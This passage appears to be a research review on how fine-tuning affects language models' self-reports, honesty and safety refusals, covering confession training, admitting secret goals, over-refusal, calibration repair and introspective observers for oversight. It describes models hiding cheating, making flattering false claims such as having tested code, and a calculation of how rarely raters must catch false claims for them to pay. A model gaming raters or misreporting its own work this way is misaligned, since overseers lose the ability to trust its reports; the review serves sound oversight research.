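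Training a model to give a fixed answer about itself is a problem for self-knowledge even if the answer is true. If the reward always favors "I have no preferences", the answer will stay the same when the model changes, so it carries no information about the model. Training a model always to claim rich experiences would have the same effect.

DeTure also predicts that a model taught to misdescribe itself on one subject will do so on others, but the study doesn't test this. The nearest evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where most models detected injected concepts better after being trained to affirm inner states, but not after being trained to hedge.

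### Training models to admit mistakes

Developers can also train models to report on themselves honestly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes 2025 work in which Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the answer's quality, and the models then rarely failed to confess misbehavior.

Rewarding the confession separately from the answer matters because an admission could otherwise lower the model's reward. If a model earns 1 for passing a test by cheating but 0 if it admits to cheating, training will favor hiding the cheating. If the confession has its own reward and cannot change the reward for the answer, the model loses nothing by admitting it. *Split Personality Training* points out that the same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so training for honesty could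 make the model worse at its ordinary work. Its method trains honest reporting into an adapter that is switched off while the model answers.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. In their 770 examples, the model gave a right or wrong answer to a simple question and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They tested it on longer tasks where its instructions gave it a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. The original model always denied having such a goal. The trained model admitted it almost every time and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases, for an F1 score of 0.98.

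This is evidence of greater honesty, not better introspection. The secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so anyone who read them could have reported it. The model also admitted to goals it had failed to carry out, so it was describing its instructions rather than its behavior. The training also made the model worse at following the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's request. It followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%.

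Li and colleagues trained one version of the model only on the answers, half of them false, and not on the admissions. Its accuracy at saying whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. So training can damage self-reports even when the training data contains none, though it is unclear whether the model became less honest or less sure which answers were true.

The researchers also used hard questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to call that answer true, in line with its apparent belief, its honesty carried over to the secret goals much better than when they trained it to call the answer false. If honesty training depends on matching the model's beliefs, developers would need new examples whenever an update changes those beliefs.

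### The seven cases compared

| Case | Likely cause | Target | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence after reward training | Penalized, though SFT also causes some of it (uncertain) | Partly model-dependent | Mostly, with a temperature correction or a reward for honest confidence |
| Refusals after harmless fine-tuning | Mostly hidden | Fixed | Yes, after 10 examples |
| Abstention after learning new facts | Hidden, overwritten or both (uncertain) | Model-dependent | Partly: the model refused more often, but hardly more selectively |
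| Confidence estimates during pretraining | Out of date | Model-dependent | Partly, with an estimator fitted to the new checkpoint |
| Self-prediction after a change in behavior | Out of date after a small update, perhaps overwritten after a larger one (uncertain) | Model-dependent | Not tested |
| Self-ratings after harm and repair | No clear loss; ratings may follow a change of character (uncertain) | Model-dependent | Ratings recovered further than behavior |
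| Detection of implanted concepts | Improved by preference training, partly hidden by trained denial | Fixed, because "yes" is always right after an injection | Removing refusals raised detection |

Some cases fit none of the three causes, because a model's report about itself can go out of date without any damage to the model. Refusals, which have a fixed target, recovered most easily. Where the target depends on the model, no case shows a full recovery from a few examples, although researchers have seldom tested for one.

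### When overconfidence is a good precedent

If a reward ignores self-reports, training does not directly push them toward inaccuracy. Any damage to them would be a side effect, and its size would depend on how much the training changed the model. Forgetting and weakened refusals would therefore be better precedents than overconfidence, much of which comes from a reward for correct answers that favors extreme probabilities.

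Overconfidence is a good precedent for other cases where the reward favors flattering self-reports. Leng and colleagues' reward models favored high stated confidence, and raters might likewise prefer a coding model that says it has tested its work. Suppose this claim adds 0.2 to the reward and the model has really tested its work half the time. Always making the claim would then add 0.2 per response, compared with an average of 0.1 for reporting accurately.

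Checking can remove this incentive if it is frequent enough. Suppose raters catch a share c of false claims and subtract 1 for each one instead of adding 0.2. A false claim then earns an average of

0.2 × (1 − c) − c = 0.2 − 1.2c

The expected reward for a false claim is positive whenever raters catch fewer than one in six. Raters are more likely to miss false claims about a model's tendencies or internal states, which are harder to check than claims about whether it ran a test. Every update that used the same reward would renew the pressure to make false claims, even if developers had corrected the model's reports in between.

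### A proposed experiment

An experiment could separate the effect of the reward from the effect of changing the weights. Researchers would first teach a chat model, as Blandfort and Pawar did, to report how often it says "yes" to various kinds of question. They would then use reinforcement learning to train copies of it on an unrelated task, such as coding. Every copy would also answer some questions about itself. Some copies would receive random rewards for these answers, others would receive higher rewards for accurate reports, and the rest would receive higher rewards for reports that made them look less agreeable than they were.

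Within each group, the researchers would limit the total weight change to one of three sizes, r. After each training step, they would scale back any change that exceeded the limit:

weights = original weights + change × min(1, r / size of change)

Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight change predicts forgetting poorly, so the experimenters should also measure the divergence on the coding task and compare copies in which it is similar. They would need to measure the model's "yes" rates again during training to reward accuracy correctly, and once more at the end to score the reports.

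If overwriting is the main cause of damage, the reports should get worse as r increases, even when the reward is random. If the reward is the main cause, the flattering reward should push the reports in one direction even when r is small, and the reward for accuracy should keep them accurate even when r is large. To check whether lost accuracy was only hidden, the researchers could retrain each copy on half of the question types and test it on the others. The two factors cannot be completely independent, because a reward can affect the reports only by changing the weights.

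## Whether protections for safety and calibration also protect self-knowledge

Researchers have several ways to keep a model's refusals and calibration intact while it learns something new. Some preserve the model's original outputs, while others make its outputs correct regardless of what they were before. These two aims mostly coincide for refusals, as long as the original model refused the right requests, but they can conflict for self-reports.

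### Safety losses over several rounds

Most studies of weakened refusals fine-tune a model only once. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples per task, and then gave the models 240 harmful requests. The share that got a harmful answer, called the attack success rate, rose on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral 7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama 3 8B.

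Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the tasks. Training on science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when it came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when it came last. The losses did not always build up. In one order, training Mistral on code in the third round lowered its rate from 72.9% to 57.9%.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Its safety score, an average of refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. Both the first and last scores look doubtful. Even with perfect scores on the other two parts, an average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 (3 × 91.4 − 200), which seems high for this model. An average of 24.9 means the three parts add up to about 75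 out of 300, and it is hard to see why training on finance and science would do so much damage to all of them. The study is better evidence about which protections work than about how much safety models lose without them.

### Replay, distillation and limits on weight changes

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Distillation penalizes the model when its outputs differ from those of an earlier copy. A third group of methods keeps the weights that matter most for the old behavior from changing much.

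Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the first two using the same 500 stored prompts, of which 350 were harmful and 150 only looked harmful. For replay, the model trained on written refusals and helpful answers to these prompts. For distillation, it had to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token:

loss = error on the new task + β × (error on the written answers) + α × (squared difference from the original model's scores)

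Setting α to 0 gives replay alone, and setting β to 0 gives distillation alone. The researchers also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that a model refuses. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
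| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

With distillation alone, Mistral's attack success rate ended 5.4 points below the original model's, and its over-refusal rate ended 5.1 points above. Distillation prevented the damage but preserved the original models' faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, even though the researchers had stored only prompts that the original model handled correctly. Unprotected fine-tuning had nearly eliminated Llama's refusals of harmless requests, and distillation brought them back.

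Replay instead moved the models toward the written answers, regardless of what the original model would have done. It also changed the models' internals more than distillation did. In Mistral, the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.718 after replay and 0.976 after distillation. Yet the distilled model complied with far more harmful requests, so an unchanged representation does not guarantee correct behavior.

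Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested more methods, but over a single round. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned it on grade-school math. Without protection, the attack success rate was 66.0%. Distillation on stored safety prompts reduced it to 0.5%, compared with Mistral's 46.7% in the other study. The results probably differ because the two studies distilled toward different models. The LLaMA2 model had just learned to refuse, while the original Mistral complied about half the time.

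Learning without forgetting is a version of distillation that needs no stored prompts and penalizes changes in the model's last-layer activations on the new task's examples. It reduced the rate to 2.7%, but when a fifth of the new training examples were harmful, the rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for distillation on stored prompts.

Restricting the weights was less successful. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving each weight away from its old value:

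penalty = (λ / 2) × sum over weights of importance × (new value − old value)²

A weight is important if small changes to it strongly affect the model's answers to the safety examples. With the penalty, the attack success rate was still 44.8% after math training but only 8.7% after code training. However, the code-trained model solved 8.5% of the coding problems, compared with 20.7% without the penalty.

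SafeAnchor restricts the weights more selectively. It looks for the few directions in weight space that most affect the model's answers to 500 safety examples, and removes most of each update's component along them. It repeats the search after every round, penalizes differences from the previous round's model, and replays safety examples if refusals decline too far. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, SafeAnchor's safety score was 85.2 after three rounds and 81.6 after five, while elastic weight consolidation scored 52.1 after three. Without the repeated search, SafeAnchor scored 80.1 after three rounds, which suggests that the directions important for safety move as the model changes.

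Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had mixed results with a simpler method that adjusts the weight changes after training. It lowered the success rate of attacks on Llama from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. At the same setting, it didn't help Mistral.

### Two ways to repair calibration

Since pretrained models are often well calibrated, one remedy for overconfidence is to move a tuned model's weights partway back toward its pretrained version. In its simplest form, merging averages the two:

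merged weights = λ × tuned weights + (1 − λ) × pretrained weights

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) mostly uses a variant that interpolates along an arc. For Gemma 3 12B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, post-training had raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.533. An even mix of the pretrained and tuned models reduced it to 0.265. The mix's accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 42.4% for the pretrained model and 39.8% for the tuned one.

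But the mix lost much of what post-training had added. The share of instructions it followed fell from 77.1% to 47.5%. Its score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language on which higher is safer, fell from 86.4 to 43.3, almost exactly the pretrained model's 43.2. Even a mix with 90% weight on the tuned model scored 58.2. Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained model, which is already public. But in their own results for Qwen2.5 7B, every mix scored slightly lower than the pretrained model, between 57.8 and 59.3 compared with 60.3.

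Merging could harm self-reports in a similar way. A merged model has its own behavior, which neither parent's self-description has to fit. Merging might also bring back false reports of implanted concepts, which the pretrained Gemma 3 27B made.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning, the method in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, does not use the pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. This mainly lowers confidence in wrong answers, because the training penalty is largest for confident mistakes. On new questions from the same datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly. On science questions from a different dataset, ECE fell from 9–13% to 2–7%, although a simple temperature correction did at least as well there for two of the four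 models.

This method trains the model to be accurate rather than to preserve its earlier behavior. The correct answers stay correct when the model changes, so developers can reuse the questions after an update, at least until the model memorizes them. Rewards for honest confidence also stay valid after an update, but labels for self-reports can become wrong because the model they describe has changed.

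### How protection can make a self-report false

In the pushback example, an update could instead make the model worse, so that it gives up correct answers 40% of the time rather than 10%. If the developer replays the model's old self-description during the update, the model still answers "10%".

Distillation on the same question has the same effect, because the earlier copy also answers "10%". A weight restriction also has this effect if it uses the old self-description to decide which directions to protect. SafeAnchor's method would remove the part of each update that changes the probability of the answer "10%", so it would protect that answer but not the ability to give a correct one.

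Adding a newly measured figure doesn't fully solve the problem if the old one stays in the training data. Suppose the training penalizes the squared distance of the reported rate r from both figures, with weight a on the new one and b on the old one. The penalty is lowest at

r = (40a + 10b) / (a + b)

With equal weights the model reports 25%, which was never its true rate.

The developer could instead distill the behavior by storing conversations in which a user pushes back and training the model to keep replying as the earlier copy did. The table shows what each choice would achieve if it worked perfectly.

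| What the developer trains on | Actual rate | Reported rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old self-description | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Old and new self-descriptions, equally weighted | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| The earlier copy's replies to pushback | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A newly measured self-description | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Preserving the behavior is the best choice when the change was an accident. But if the update was meant to cut the rate from 40% to 10%, distillation would work against the update, just as it kept Mistral answering harmful requests.

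In *Introspective Coupling*, a model trained on labels describing its old behavior still usually described its new behavior correctly, provided the change was limited. The training set had many varied examples, most of them probably still correct, so the model could learn a general rule of describing what it would do. A model trained on a few fixed self-descriptions, repeated word for word, is much less likely to learn that rule. Stored self-reports are therefore probably safest when they are numerous and varied, and when the developer removes those that an update has made false.

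### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses distillation to preserve a model's behavior while the model learns to report on that behavior. The researchers added an observer role to the usual user and assistant roles in Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant, either before it responds ("what will it do?") or afterwards ("why did it do that?").

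For questions about future behavior, the researchers sampled five assistant responses to each prompt and had another model write questions and answers about them. For questions about past behavior, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and trained the observer to infer it from the response. They then used reinforcement learning to train the observer to predict, for instance, how often the assistant would show a behavior if someone edited the prompt, with a Brier score rewarding accurate probabilities. Throughout training, they used distillation to keep the assistant close to the original Qwen model, partly because the labels described the original assistant. Without distillation, the assistant would have drifted away from the behavior the observer was learning to describe.

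The observer's tests covered five kinds of problem behavior. In the sycophancy test, for example, a user asked for a moral verdict and gave an opinion, and the observer had to predict whether the assistant's verdict would have been different without that opinion. The observer's mean AUROC across all five was 0.907, compared with 0.864 for training the assistant to be honest, 0.828 for a larger outside model that read the conversations, and 0.776 for simply asking the assistant.

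The researchers trained two larger models from other families on the observer's data, and they scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights. But an outside model without this training did much better than both, so not sharing the weights can't be the only reason for their low scores. The gap between the observer's 0.907 and the untrained outside model's 0.828 is a fairer estimate of the observer's advantage. The observer was weaker at predicting responses before the assistant wrote them. It answered 63% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while an activation oracle, an adapter trained to answer questions about a model's activations, got 71%.

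Distillation changed the assistant's responses somewhat. On the changed assistant, the observer's mean AUROC was 0.899. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.892, up from 0.776, so the observer lost almost all of its advantage over ordinary questions. The researchers could not tell whether the assistant had become better at describing itself or had changed in ways that made its behavior easier to judge.

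The small drop from 0.907 to 0.899 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the observer would stay accurate after real updates to the assistant. The change in the assistant was an unintended side effect that distillation was limiting, and the main experiments include no later fine-tuning on a new task. An average over all conversations can also hide failures on the few where the assistant's behavior changed. A harder test, like the contrast sets for confidence estimates, would use only those conversations. The researchers suggest training the observer on fresh samples from the current assistant to keep its labels up to date, but they did not try it.

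### Reporters in detachable adapters

Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter doesn't require the model to stay the same. It is trained on differently fine-tuned copies of the model, and no fixed description is right for all of them, so it has to draw on the copy it is attached to. Fitting a confidence estimator to several checkpoints applies the same idea.

The adapter also helped an automated auditor, a language model that investigated the 56 models with hidden behaviors and made ten guesses about each. The auditor found the behavior 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In another test, the researchers trained nine models on encrypted text to comply with encrypted harmful requests. Automated summaries of the adapter's reports identified the loss of refusals at least once for seven of the nine models, although none of the adapter's training examples involved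 encryption.

Training on a wider variety of models helped, but the gains were limited. When the researchers trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on seven categories of behavior instead of one, correct reports of new behaviors from familiar categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On the models with hidden behaviors, the rate rose only from 1.9% to 10.0%, and it stopped improving after five categories.

The adapter's false reports are a serious weakness. When the researchers attached it to the original model, it often described behaviors from its training examples that the model didn't have. A developer who used it to check a harmless update could therefore get a list of invented problems. An extra round of preference training, which favored accurate reports over plausible but false ones, improved the results but didn't solve the problem. The adapter's training also gives it no way to report how often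 a behavior occurs. It might report that a model gives in to users, but not whether this happens 10% or 40% of the time.

A detachable adapter has two advantages over an observer trained into the assistant's own weights. The developer can remove it during an update so that the update can't overwrite it, and it can't affect the assistant while it is switched off, which is why *Split Personality Training* uses one. But the update still changes the model, and the adapter may then misread it. The activation oracle avoided this problem when Qwen's assistant shifted during observer training, since the oracle's average score rose, but the shift was small. Yoshida and colleagues' adapters did only slightly better than a constant answer at reporting how a model's safety had changed.

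The two designs are closer than they appear. The observer is a low-rank adapter, and its best-known result, 0.907, came from judging conversations with the original assistant. A developer could leave the adapter off while the assistant works and switch it on only to ask questions.

### Which protections should carry over

Replay should transfer well to self-reports with a fixed right answer. If a model can detect implanted concepts, developers could store injection trials and replay them as they do refusals. They would also need to store enough trials without an injection to prevent false alarms, which correspond to over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that raising the share of harmless prompts in Mistral's stored examples from 30% to 50% lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

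Distillation on ordinary conversations should also help indirectly, by limiting how much the model's answers change. If it were used on questions about the model itself, it would train the model to keep giving its old answers.

For tendencies that an update is supposed to change, developers need new measurements. To estimate a rate near 40% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, they need about

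1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 370 conversations

Measuring 100 tendencies would therefore take about 37,000 conversations after each update, which is manageable for a monthly release but burdensome for a product that changes every few hours.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training the model itself on the new figures can also change the rates they describe. A detachable reporter would avoid this, because the developer could measure the model with the adapter off and then train only the adapter, leaving the measured behavior unchanged. None of the studies discussed here tests this combination over several rounds of fine-tuning. Nor do they train an introspection adapter on successive versions of one model, which would be closer to continual learning than training it on separate variants.

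Such a reporter could still succeed by memorizing the list of measured rates, but the developer could get the same information from the list. To be useful, the reporter would have to be accurate about tendencies that nobody had measured since the update.
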